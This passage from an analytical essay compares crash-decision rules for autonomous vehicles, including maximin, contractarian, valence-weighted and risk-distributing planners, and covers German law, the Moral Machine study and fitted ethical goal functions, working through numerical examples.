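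Another objection is that the rule rewards people for being fragile, since it protects whoever is least likely to survive. Philosophical Disquisitions considers this incentive overstated because such crashes are rare, which agrees with the motorcycle helmet figures given earlier. A further objection is that survival isn't the only thing that matters. Leben accepts that the program could include how many years of healthy life each person has left, but the program would need this information about everyone on the street.

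The third step is also ambiguous, because the instruction to remove the tied figures could mean removing one from each list or removing all of them. Suppose every collision is certain to kill. Braking gives one survivor and four deaths, and swerving gives four survivors and one death. The lowest survival probability is 0 for both actions, so they tie. If the program removes one zero from each list, the next lowest figure is still 0 for braking but 1 for swerving, and the car swerves. If it removes all the zeros, only ones remain on both lists, and the car tosses a coin between killing one person and killing four. An engineer would have to choose one of these readings, and a published rule would have to specify which.

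Leben's rule and the contractarian rule of de Moura and colleagues both draw on Rawls, but they can choose different actions. Suppose one action does harms of 2, 3, 3 and 4 to four people, and another does 3 to the first person and none to the others. Leben's maximin rule picks the second action because its largest harm is 3 rather than 4. The contractarian rule starts with the first action, which spreads harm more evenly, and can't switch to the second because the first person would be worse off. The total harm is then 12 instead of 3. A manufacturer that said its cars follow Rawls would therefore tell the public very little about how they choose.

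As well as drawing on Rawls, Leben argues in *Ethics for Robots* (2019) that morality evolved to solve the problem of cooperation between self-interested individuals, and that maximin is the best solution, in the way that one bridge design can be better than another. A company could use this argument to explain why it chose the rule. It could also explain any crash in a sentence, for example by saying that the passenger would have had a 1% chance of surviving and each pedestrian had 5%. The pedestrians' families could understand that explanation perfectly and still think the decision monstrous.

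### Forbidding some acts outright

Every rule described so far ranks the available actions, so it can justify any action if the alternatives are bad enough. De Moura and colleagues accept that some acts may be unjustifiable even if they minimise harm, and want later versions of the program to include prohibitions.

When Evans and colleagues revised the contractarian rule in 2023, they added two prohibitions. The car must obey the traffic code even in a dilemma, and it must not endanger uninvolved people, which could mean never driving on the pavement. Among the remaining actions, it chooses the one that minimises the largest expected harm to any one person while keeping everyone else's expected harm below a danger threshold, which designers would set from the probability of serious injury. If it can't keep everyone below the threshold, it prioritises people according to weights on their claims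 to safety.

They justify the first prohibition by arguing that the traffic code already settles conflicts between road users, and that a person harmed by a car that broke the code would have grounds to complain and perhaps to sue. The same researchers would let a car cross a solid line to avoid hitting a child. Oddly, though, if every action would end in a crash and crossing the line would only make the collision milder, this prohibition would keep the car in its lane.

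Prohibitions must also leave the car at least one permitted action. Leben points out that a law against harming people cannot be followed when every action, including doing nothing, harms someone. On most streets a car can obey a ban on driving onto the pavement, but it cannot obey a ban on killing in the tunnel case, where every option kills someone.

Singh's theorem prover applies Kant's test to principles of action and classifies an act as obligatory, permissible or prohibited. It proves that lying is wrong from two assumptions: a lie works only if someone believes it, and nobody would believe a statement if everyone told falsehoods about it. The program finds joking permissible because a joke doesn't need anyone to believe it. The proof is the explanation, so a critic can see exactly which assumption to attack. For a crash, a proof would be a more detailed explanation than a total of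 expected harms because it would include the moral premises.

Singh mentions a car that must hit either three pedestrians or a tree but does not work through the case. A crash would also involve uncertainty, which the examples of lies and jokes lack, because the car can only estimate how likely each outcome is. De Moura and colleagues object that two other logical methods leave out probabilities. The method by Bonnemains and colleagues sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, and the one by Berreby and colleagues describes dilemmas in a formal language. A rule that forbids killing needs a probability threshold before it can apply to a 3% chance of killing, and the logic does not supply one. Singh in turn objects to Markov decision processes, which do use probabilities, because they assume that ethical rewards can be added up. Many philosophers deny this. The utilitarian rule makes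 the same assumption about harms, but maximin does not, because it compares people's chances one by one.

*Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019), a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Vienna, represents a crash as a network of arguments that attack one another. In its example, an autonomous car is driving through a tunnel when a drunk driver swerves into its lane. Going straight would kill the car's passenger and the drunk driver, while turning left would save them both but kill a motorcyclist.

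Each argument belongs to one of two values, good consequences or moral duty. An attack succeeds unless the argument under attack belongs to the higher-ranked value. For instance, "change lanes if that means the fewest deaths" and "never take an action that kills someone" attack each other, so the car turns left if consequences rank higher and goes straight on if duty does. Two arguments survive under either ranking: letting the passenger die is less bad than actively killing someone, and the possibility that the drunk driver will cause another accident does not outweigh a certain death.

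An explanation from this method would consist of the surviving arguments and the ranking of the values, which is close to how people argue about such cases. It also makes mistakes easy to see. When duty is ranked first, the surviving arguments include both one that the car should give priority to its passenger and one that it should go straight on, which kills her. Both survive because Jeromela, as he acknowledges, left out an attack between them to keep the network small. As with proofs, someone still has to choose the premises and rank the values, and here the ranking determines whether the motorcyclist dies.

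In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Louise Dennis and colleagues examined how we can be sure that a program follows the ethical policy its designers gave it. Their program ranks ethical principles by importance and selects the plan whose violations are least serious. They used model checking, which examines every possible run of a program within a model, to prove that their program always selects the most ethical plan available, given its information about the situation.

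A proof of this kind would support the explanation given to a victim's family, though it would not itself explain the crash. It is much better evidence for a company's claim that its car follows a stated rule than a few hundred test drives. A car running a verified version of the egalitarian rule would still hit both pedestrians every time, because the proof covers only the step from information to choice. It can't show that the information was right or that the principles were in the right order.

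### Whether the car deliberates

De Moura and colleagues call the program's choice "ethical deliberation". Three years later, in a chapter that four of the five researchers wrote together, Evans and colleagues deny that a machine can deliberate morally. They argue that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding what they refer to. It can calculate with numbers for harm without understanding what an injury is or why its designers thought harm mattered. They add that people's moral judgement draws on history, a lifetime of education and a view of what makes a good life, and that nobody can reduce concepts such as dignity to a calculation. The designers deliberate when they choose the rule, which the car then applies by calculation.

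In 2006, the philosopher James Moor distinguished machines whose designers have simply made them safe, such as a cash machine that gives out the right amount, from *explicit ethical agents*, which represent ethical principles and use them to work out what to do. He kept another category, full ethical agents, for beings with consciousness and free will, such as adult humans. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, tried to build an explicit ethical agent by programming a small robot to decide when to remind a patient to take her medicine and when to tell a doctor that she had refused. According to Evans and colleagues, the Andersons believe that giving machines general ethical principles is possible, and necessary if people and machines are to get along.

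The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Moor did not claim that an explicit ethical agent understands anything, and Evans and colleagues do want a car to calculate with principles that its designers borrowed from moral theory. *The Implementation of Ethical Decision Procedures in Autonomous Systems* (2021), a Sorbonne dissertation, describes artificial moral agents as systems in which explicit normative principles constrain the decision procedures. The simulated car meets that definition, but by the standard of Evans and colleagues, no car will ever be a moral agent. The remaining dispute is whether deliberation requires understanding, and the answer would not change how a car behaves if it applies its rule correctly.

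In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) require only that a vehicle's behaviour align with people's values, intentions and expectations. On this view, the reasons can be people's rather than the car's, as long as the car responds to them.

The dispute affects how a company should word its explanations. "The car judged that your daughter should bear the risk" would be misleading if Evans and colleagues are right, and it would also distract the family from the people who made the decision. A better explanation would give the predicted harms, the rule, and the names of those who adopted it. If a car sped up and hit both pedestrians, its records could show that the score was 46.05 against 50.00, but the family would have to ask the designers why anyone thought that score was a good way to choose.

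## Which facts about people the criteria may use, and who sets them

A criterion can be clear, well known and explainable and still use facts about people that it shouldn't, as in the earlier example of a rule that always hits the oldest person. The rules that de Moura and colleagues simulated avoided this problem because the only information their program had about people was their position, their movement and whether they were on foot or in a vehicle.

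### Claims, valences and moral profiles

Evans and colleagues developed Ethical Valence Theory to let a vehicle consider who people are as well as how badly it would hurt them. In this theory, every road user has a *claim* to safety, which is stronger the worse the person's injury would be. Each road user also has a *valence*, a weight that strengthens or weakens the claim according to facts such as age. A *moral profile* settles conflicts between the claims of the vehicle's passengers and those of people outside it.

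Claims are supposed to reflect what morality requires, and valences what the public will accept. Evans and colleagues don't prescribe which facts a valence should use, but mention professions and socio-economic levels as possibilities. They later warned against turning valences into a measure of popularity, and wanted them to reflect things like vulnerability, fairness and liability.

Their example ranking puts young pedestrians first, followed by old pedestrians, young car passengers, old car passengers, adult pedestrians and adult car passengers. They based it on research suggesting that people in western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable. The age groups overlap at 18, since "young" covers ages 0 to 18 and "adult" covers 18 to 65. The ranking also places a pedestrian of 64 below a car passenger of 66, although the pedestrian has no car to protect her.

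Age can enter the calculation in two ways. An old pedestrian is more likely to die from a given impact, which strengthens her claim, and a society may value the old more or less than the young, which changes her valence. These effects can conflict. In an invented example, a car must hit either an 80-year-old, who would have a 40% chance of dying, or a 30-year-old, who would have a 10% chance. A car that minimises expected deaths would hit the younger person, while one that follows a public preference for the young might hit the older. A company that said only that its cars "take age into account" would not have disclosed which person the car would hit.

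### The risk-averse altruist at two speeds

The risk-averse altruist profile protects whoever has the highest valence unless this puts the car's own passengers at severe risk. Evans and colleagues try it on a car carrying one young passenger and two adults. The car can swerve left into an oncoming car, go straight on and hit a young pedestrian, or swerve right into a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence, followed by the people in the other car and then the car's own passengers.

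A collision counts as severe if the difference in velocity exceeds 7.78 metres per second for a frontal crash or 6.94 for a crash with a pedestrian. These limits come from accident data, and the chance of a serious injury at each is roughly 10%.

| Car's speed and what it hits | Velocity difference (m/s) | Expected harm to own passengers | Expected harm to pedestrian | Expected harm to people in other car |
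|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, other car | 23.1 | 7.02 | 1.57 | 15.12 |
| 15 m/s, pedestrian | 14.1 | 2.46 | 12.57 | 1.68 |
| 15 m/s, wall | 14.2 | 12.64 | 1.57 | 0 |
| 7.5 m/s, other car | 14.87 | 4.08 | 0.56 | 9.76 |
| 7.5 m/s, pedestrian | 5.63 | 1.12 | 4.51 | 1.08 |
| 7.5 m/s, wall | 6.07 | 4.86 | 0.56 | 0 |

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), every collision is above its limit, so the profile switches to protecting the car's passengers, and the car hits the pedestrian. At half that speed, hitting the pedestrian and hitting the wall are both below their limits, so the car protects the pedestrian and hits the wall.

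Evans and colleagues also describe a *threshold egoist*, which protects the car's passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk. It makes the opposite choice to the altruist at both speeds. At 54 km/h, the "egoist" hits the wall and the "altruist" runs over the child, so someone who chose a profile by its name could easily expect the wrong behaviour.

Age alone can decide whom the car hits. If a 40-year-old stood in the child's place, her valence would be lower than that of the car's passengers, one of whom is young. A threshold egoist car, by definition, would then not sacrifice its passengers for her, and at 54 km/h it would hit her instead of the wall.

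The choice of collision also depends on how severity is measured. Evans and colleagues use the difference in velocity between the car and whatever it hits. But in the slower crash with the other car, the passengers' own velocity changes by at most 5.1 metres per second, which is below the limit of 7.78. If designers used that change in velocity instead, the car could choose among all three collisions under the altruist profile. Hitting the other car and hitting the wall carry the same expected harm to the pedestrian, 0.56, and the program breaks ties in favour of its own passengers. It would therefore hit the other car, with an expected harm of 9.76 to the people inside that car, even though hitting the wall would spare them. Harm to them doesn't affect the choice because the profile protects only the person or group with the highest valence.

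### From classes to weights

In 2023, Evans and colleagues turned valences into numerical weights. The weights apply in ordinary driving, where they multiply the penalties for coming close to someone or colliding, so a car keeps further away from people with a strong claim. In a dilemma situation, they multiply each person's expected harm in the three ethical rules. The utilitarian rule, for example, becomes

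minimise Σ wₖ × Hₖ(a)

where wₖ is the weight of road user k. If a car must do 4 units of harm to a child or 6 to an adult, the unweighted rule hits the child. If the child has a weight of 2 and the adult a weight of 1, the weighted harms are 8 and 6, and the car hits the adult. The weighted rule is no harder to explain, but a weight of 2 also means that one child counts as much as two adults facing the same injury, and a company that publishes the weight should say so.

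Evans and colleagues propose fitting the weights to selected dilemma cases. Whoever selects the cases and the desired answers then makes the moral choice.

Evans and colleagues state the prohibitions on breaking the traffic code and on endangering uninvolved people only for the contractarian rule. They argue that uninvolved people may not know about the danger and may not have chosen to take part in the interaction that caused it. The utilitarian rule, as they write it, allows the car to drive onto the pavement if that lowers the total.

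### The German code

Germany is much stricter about the use of personal facts. The federal transport minister appointed a commission whose report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, in unavoidable accidents. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

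Germany's federal government sent parliament a plan for acting on the report two months later (Bundesregierung, 2017), and parliament made part of the code binding in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one thing or another, it must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority. If every alternative endangers human life, it must not give anyone additional weight based on personal features.

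Evans and colleagues' example ranking would break these rules because it uses age. They acknowledge the conflict and think the German code allows only categories based on circumstances, such as cyclist and pedestrian. A rule could still give pedestrians priority because they have no bodywork to protect them.

It is less clear whether a car may use age to predict injuries. The ban on distinctions by physical constitution seems to forbid this, since a car that spares an 80-year-old because her bones are brittle distinguishes by constitution. If so, the car in the example with a 40% and a 10% chance of death would have to ignore age and treat the two people alike. If it chose between them at random, it would cause 0.25 expected deaths instead of 0.1.

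A program that may not use age could still treat most children differently from most adults if it may use height as a proxy. According to Evans and colleagues, a car's cameras could detect height, a helmet or an adult pushing a stroller. A ban on personal features is therefore easier to enforce if the published criterion lists every fact the program may use. Engineers can then rerun recorded scenes, as in the earlier test of faithfulness, to check that unlisted facts, such as height, do not affect the program's decision.

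The word "uninvolved" also needs defining, because two possible definitions could lead to opposite results. For Evans and colleagues, a pedestrian who steps into the road is involved, because her action helped to create the dilemma. The Commission's wording concerns people who generate the risks of mobility, which could mean people who use vehicles. On that reading, the child in the tunnel problem is uninvolved and the passenger is involved.

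### Whether dilemmas can be standardised

Rule 8 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving appears to contradict the demand for stated criteria. It says that decisions in a genuine dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, depend on the actual situation and the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it, so they cannot be clearly standardised or programmed in a way that is ethically unquestionable. The Commission's legal argument is that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court makes that judgement afterwards, knowing all the circumstances, and nobody can readily turn it into a general rule beforehand.

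This is a good argument against claiming that a crash rule is *right*, but a weaker one against stating a rule. A car cannot consult a court, and it will do something in any case. The Commission's standard, that a rule be ethically unquestionable, is also much harder to meet than explainability.

The Commission itself partly states a criterion. Its bans on using personal features and on sacrificing uninvolved people are general rules, fixed in advance, for exactly the situations that Rule 8 describes. It also suggests that programming a vehicle to minimise the number of victims could be acceptable if this lowers the risk to every road user equally. Such a program would have been in the interest of even the person it later sacrifices, because before the crash nobody knew who that would be. Under Rule 12, guidance on programming automated vehicles should be as transparent as possible, communicated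 to the public and reviewed by an independent body.

Rule 8 counts against a complete ranking of people, which would determine whom the car should spare in every pairing. A criterion could work without such a ranking by excluding certain facts, forbidding certain manoeuvres, minimising harm among the remaining options and drawing lots if they are equally harmful. A family who asked why the car hit their daughter could still get a true answer.

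### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to find out which facts people would use is *The Moral Machine experiment*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018). Visitors to their website judged crashes involving an autonomous vehicle with failed brakes. Each session had 13 scenarios, each with two possible outcomes shown as drawings. The scenarios varied nine things: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

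Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each raised a character's chance of being spared. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare women, fit people and people of high status, for example choosing executives over homeless people.

The researchers then sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Taiwan, and much stronger in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America. The Southern cluster also showed a weaker preference for humans over pets. Preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people crossing legally were similar in all three.

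Despite its 40 million decisions, the sample is not representative, because visitors chose to take part and many were young, college-educated men. *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (Rhim, Lee et al., 2021) reviews further objections to such studies. The scenarios offer two ready-made outcomes and leave out regulations and responsibility for the crash. They also encourage people to decide whom to kill based on personal features, which Rule 9 forbids.

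More realistic cases make other facts important. In one that Rhim and colleagues describe, the participant is driving a truck on a rural road when a small car changes lanes into its path. The driver can brake and turn, which slightly injures him and kills the careless driver, or leave the road and hit a utility pole, which seriously injures him and nobody else. The difficult question is how much fault should count. Faulhaber and colleagues put participants in a virtual car and had them choose between two lanes, with human figures of various ages and group sizes in the way. Participants still knew exactly whom they would hit.

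### Preferences and public rules

Awad and colleagues claimed only that anyone writing ethical rules for machines should be aware of public morality, not that cars should obey their results. Others used the data to build decision models. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that such models would build popular bias into vehicles. Designers could leave out race and ethnicity, but they would then be making their own ethical choice, and the resulting values would neither reflect the culture accurately nor be grounded in ethics. Adding up people's votes does not produce a utilitarian answer either, because people may choose for reasons unrelated to how much good an outcome does.

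Following people's preferences has some merit, since people may refuse to use cars whose behaviour they find repugnant. Evans and colleagues take this concern seriously, and borrow Leben's phrase "morally superior robot villains" for machines that follow a pure theory against everyone's expectations. But a public rule has to be defensible to the person it harms, and a preference is a fact about the person choosing. If a car killed a homeless man to spare an executive, telling his sister that most visitors to a website preferred to spare executives would explain the decision but give her no reason to accept it.

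Age is harder to dismiss as a criterion than status because everyone who grows old was young first. A rule that favours the young could therefore benefit each person at some stage of life, unlike a rule that favours one sex or the rich. However, someone who is already 75 when autonomous vehicles arrive would only be disadvantaged by it. The rule would also require vehicles to estimate people's ages from camera images. The German ban avoids both problems but ignores something that many people sincerely think matters.

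### A goal function fitted to people's choices

In the Utrecht doctoral thesis *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, Gros (2026) tries to turn public judgements into a formula more carefully than a website vote does. Gros starts from Augmented Utilitarianism, which considers the agent's character and the nature of the act as well as the consequences. The aim is an *ethical goal function*, which scores each available action by adding up weighted moral attributes. Reed Mobility (2024) describes a proposal to require self-driving vehicles to follow such functions, which would express society's expectations mathematically.

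Gros, Kester and colleagues, in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), estimated the weights by discrete choice modelling, which infers what people value from the options they pick. Of the 89 people they recruited on a Dutch university campus, 78% were students and only 8% travelled mainly by car. They removed two who failed checks. Each participant read 24 scenarios and, for each one, chose one of two actions or no action. The scenarios differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's age and responsibility for the danger, the legality of the car's action, and environmental damage.

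If one action leads to no harm or minor injury and the other to severe injury or death, the function selects the less harmful one. Otherwise it adds up the weights and selects the action with the higher score. These are some of the weights for severe cases.

| Attribute | Level | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Severe injury | 0.45 |
| | Death | −0.70 |
| Age of victim | 80 or over | 0 |
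| | 20 to 49 | −1.77 |
| | Child | −1.30 |
| Victim's responsibility | Ran into the road without looking | 0 |
| | On a crossing, not responsible | −1.89 |
| Car's action | Briefly enters a bus lane | −1.71 |
| | Speeds by 10 to 20 km/h in a residential area | −1.24 |

Suppose the car must either kill an 80-year-old or severely injure a 30-year-old, with everything else equal. Killing the older person scores −0.70. Injuring the younger one scores 0.45 − 1.77 = −1.32, so the car kills the 80-year-old. The first stage doesn't prevent this, because it puts severe injury and death in the same group. Under the same function, the car would also kill someone who ran into the road rather than severely injure someone on a crossing. The function also penalises entering a bus lane more than speeding past people's homes.

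Some of these differences are probably noise. The weights for the 20-to-49 group and for children have standard errors of about 0.65, so the data don't show reliably that participants cared more about young adults than about children. Many of the estimates were also so strongly correlated that the researchers dropped or merged several before testing the model. The simplified model predicted 63.8% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement between participants was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually want for even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues attribute the low agreement to real moral disagreement and present the function as a proof of concept.

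Gros and colleagues' follow-up questions distinguish what people prefer from what they think the rule should be better than the Moral Machine did. When participants could say which attributes a car should always consider, all of them named physical harm and only 10% named age. Some were unsure whether it was right to use age. Yet age influenced their choices, and Gros and colleagues point out that German law prohibits using it. A function fitted to these choices would give weight to age, even though few participants would have included that weight in a rule.

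Anyone can add up the scores, but the only reason for each weight, as with the fitted reward weights discussed earlier, is that it fits the data, in this case the choices of 87 people. Gros and colleagues intend to improve on this with a feedback loop in which the public sees the car's simulated decisions and the reasoning behind them, and designers revise the function in response. But the thesis found that more immersive presentations, such as 3D video, make people's judgements more outcome-oriented, so the weights would depend partly on whether the researchers used text or video.

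### Who should set the criteria

Leaving the choice to the owner would respect people's differing values. *The ethical knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a hypothetical dial in the car that runs from altruistic through impartial to egoistic and sets how much the passengers' lives count against other people's. Suppose swerving does 3 units of expected harm to the passenger and going straight does 5 to a pedestrian. If the dial gives the passenger a weight of w and the pedestrian 1 − w, the car swerves when 3w < 5(1 − w), that is, when w is below 0.625.

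The setting would make a crash easy to explain, and it would identify a person who had chosen the priority. But pedestrians could know only that such dials exist, not how the owner of an approaching car had set one. Many owners would probably set the dial to favour themselves. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) notes that in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, participants agreed less with minimising casualties when they imagined a colleague or relative in the car. Owners could reasonably choose how much risk to accept for themselves, but it is much harder to see why they should choose it for people outside the car, who have no say in the setting.

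Manufacturers know most about what their cars can detect and control, and they have to set the technical constants regardless of who decides the rest. But they also have a commercial reason to favour the people inside the car, who are their customers. If each company chose which facts about people its cars could use, pedestrians would have to recognise a car's make to know how it would treat them.

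Surveys let pedestrians express their views and can show that a proposed rule would horrify people. They can't settle which facts about people the criteria may use, because a majority may prefer something it has no right to impose on the people it disadvantages. Evans and colleagues would review profiles and valences regularly as public opinion and the law change, which is sensible if reviewers can also conclude that the public is wrong.

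A legislature is better placed to decide which facts a car may use, because it has to publish its decision, its laws bind every manufacturer, and most of the adults at risk can vote it out. Its rules may still be incomplete. Section 1e, for example, forbids a car to weigh two pedestrians by their age or sex, but it doesn't specify which way the car should steer if it cannot stop and has one pedestrian to its left and the other to its right.

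## Whether dilemmas need a procedure of their own

Section 1e leaves open how a car should choose between two pedestrians. A rule for that choice is worth writing only if cars will sometimes face it, and some engineers think they won't. Others accept that some collisions are unavoidable but doubt that a car should have a separate procedure for them.

### The objection that dilemmas don't happen

David Twohig, a former department head at the robotaxi company Waymo, thinks journalists and philosophers discuss the trolley problem but engineers do not. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports his argument that an autonomous car must never end up in such situations, because its designers program it to avoid them and it never reacts too late, as a human might. Volvo Autonomous Solutions takes a similar view.

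But even a car that always reacts promptly may not have room to stop. At 30 km/h, a car that reacts in a fifth of a second and brakes hard needs about 6 metres to stop. If a child steps out from behind a parked van 3 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time. To be sure of stopping for a child 1 metre ahead, the car would have to pass every parked van at under 10 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that nobody could drive if they had to allow for the worst that other people might do. They ask only that a car take reasonable care, for instance by not hitting anyone from behind. A car that meets this standard may cause no crashes itself, but other people's mistakes can still leave it without a safe option. In simulations by de Moura and colleagues, two pedestrians stepping into the road while another vehicle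 approached was enough to cause this.

Twohig describes what engineers aim for, not how often they will fail. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, expect dilemmas to be extremely rare but still want developers to prepare for them, so that vehicles behave consistently. Crash reports alone can't establish how often dilemmas occur if they record only what a car hit, and not whether every other manoeuvre would also have caused a collision. Companies would also have to release their planners' predictions from just before each crash. Even a very low rate adds up across a fleet. If a dilemma arose once in 200 million kilometres (an invented figure), cars driving 10 billion kilometres a year would face 50 of them.

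A different objection, made by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), is that ordinary situations matter more than dilemmas. Suryana and colleagues take up his examples, such as approaching a crossing with a limited view. Slowing down protects any pedestrians there but holds up traffic, and the same software makes this choice in every car of the fleet. This is a good reason to study ordinary driving as well as collisions, since the car needs a response to both.

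Unrealistic cases are also useful. The tunnel problem isolates the question of how much the passenger's safety counts against someone else's, because its outcomes are certain. Passing a cyclist on a narrow road raises the same question with much smaller probabilities of harm, so it is odd to program a car to address it only when a crash is certain.

### The switch at certainty

De Moura and colleagues' program applies an ethical rule only if every action leads to a collision. Taken literally, this means a car treats a 99% chance of a collision quite differently from a 100% chance.

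Suppose a pedestrian is in the road. If the car brakes in its lane, it may hit her and do 50 units of harm. If it steers into a barrier, it will certainly do 2 units of harm to its passenger. The numbers are invented.

| Chance of hitting the pedestrian | Expected harm of braking in lane | Expected harm of hitting the barrier | Does every action collide? | The car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
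| 1% | 0.5 | 2 | No | Brake in lane |
| 50% | 25 | 2 | No | Brake in lane |
| 99% | 49.5 | 2 | No | Brake in lane |
| 100% | 50 | 2 | Yes | Hit the barrier |

The pedestrian is much better off if the car has no chance of missing her than if it has a 1% chance. In the third row, the company would have to tell her family that the car ran her over because it had a chance of missing her.

A lower threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the program counted any action with at least a 50% chance of a crash as a collision, the car would still brake in its lane at 49%, with an expected harm of 24.5 instead of 2. A threshold of 4% would be right here, but only because the expected harm of steering towards the barrier (2) is 4% of the harm of hitting the pedestrian (50). If hitting the pedestrian did 10 units of harm, the right threshold would be 20%. Predictions also fluctuate, so a car near the threshold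 might start to steer towards the barrier and then go back to braking in its lane.

The mixed design considered earlier, which uses a stated rule in dilemma situations and an opaque system otherwise, has the same weakness. Its designers would have to choose when to switch to the rule, and in some crashes that choice would matter more than the rule itself.

### A planner that distributes risk

The discontinuity at 100% disappears if the car always considers expected harm. Every manoeuvre puts someone at some risk. A car that moves left to give a cyclist more space, for example, gets closer to oncoming traffic. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner built around this idea.

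They define a road user's risk as the probability of a collision times the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where other people will go, with a probability for each position, and the planner calculates the chance of a collision from this. As in the program of de Moura and colleagues, harm depends on the person's change of velocity, which for road user A in a collision with B is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

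where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, her velocity changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. A curve fitted to American crash records, with an allowance for which part of the vehicle takes the impact, then gives a harm between 0 and 1 based on the probability of serious injury. There is one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The model leaves out age, gender and damage to property.

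At each step, the planner generates many possible paths and calculates every road user's risk on each. It uses the highest risk each road user faces at any moment along the path, because the risks at successive moments aren't independent. It then applies a cap, the *maximum acceptable risk*. A car may follow a path above the cap only if it has no better kind of path, so it may have to stay behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous. Geisslinger and colleagues note that authorities already set such limits implicitly through speed limits and rules on following distance.

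Among the paths within the cap, the car takes the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and travel time. The cost for risk combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk across all road users.
- J_E is the average difference between any two road users' risks.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
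- J_R adds up each person's risk times r, a number from 0 to just under 1 for how far that person is responsible for the danger.

Suppose a car must pass between a cyclist and a stationary lorry. Hitting the cyclist would do 0.5 harm to her and 0.05 to the passenger, and hitting the lorry would do 0.6 to the passenger. On a path close to the cyclist, the car has a 2% chance of hitting her, so her risk is 0.010 and the passenger's is 0.001. On a path close to the lorry, it has a 1.2% chance of hitting the cyclist and a 1% chance of hitting the lorry, so both risks are 0.006. If each principle has a weight of 1 and nobody is responsible, the costs are as follows.

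| Path | J_B | J_E | J_M with γ = 5 | Total with γ = 5 | J_M with γ = 10 | Total with γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 0.0055 | 0.0090 | 0.0313 | 0.0458 | 0.0010 | 0.0155 |
| Close to the lorry | 0.0060 | 0 | 0.0778 | 0.0838 | 0.0060 | 0.0120 |

The car passes close to the cyclist when γ = 5 and close to the lorry when γ = 10. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced γ because J_M doesn't account for how unlikely the worst harm usually is, but a designer can't choose between these two values on that basis.

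The responsibility term has a fault as printed. With four road users, J_B includes a quarter of each person's risk. If a pedestrian runs out and has r = 0.5, the formula adds 0.25 of her risk and subtracts 0.5 of it, so on these two terms the car's score improves as her risk rises. Geisslinger and colleagues gave both terms the same weight to prevent this. Dividing J_R by the number of road users would fix the fault.

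Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" planner, which considers only the risk to its own car, and a standard one that ignores risk. They gave all the principles equal weight but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, and pedestrians and cyclists to much less. In the simulated crashes, however, the two planners did similar harm to pedestrians and cyclists, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of crashes. The ethical planner clearly reduces the risks it calculates, but the evidence that it would reduce injuries is weaker.

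*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) objects that Geisslinger's planner considers risk only from the autonomous car's perspective. If a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, it may have calculated that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver doesn't know what the car will do. The paper also claims that the planner ignores differences in severity. This seems wrong, because the planner's harm formula gives the lighter party the larger change in velocity.

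Their own planner can minimise the risk estimated from the car's viewpoint, from other road users' viewpoint, or the average of the two. In 683 simulated scenarios, using the average instead of the car's estimate alone raised the car's own risk by 7% to 9% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8% to 22%. The researchers had to set by hand how uncertain the other road users were about the car, so these percentages may not carry over to real traffic.

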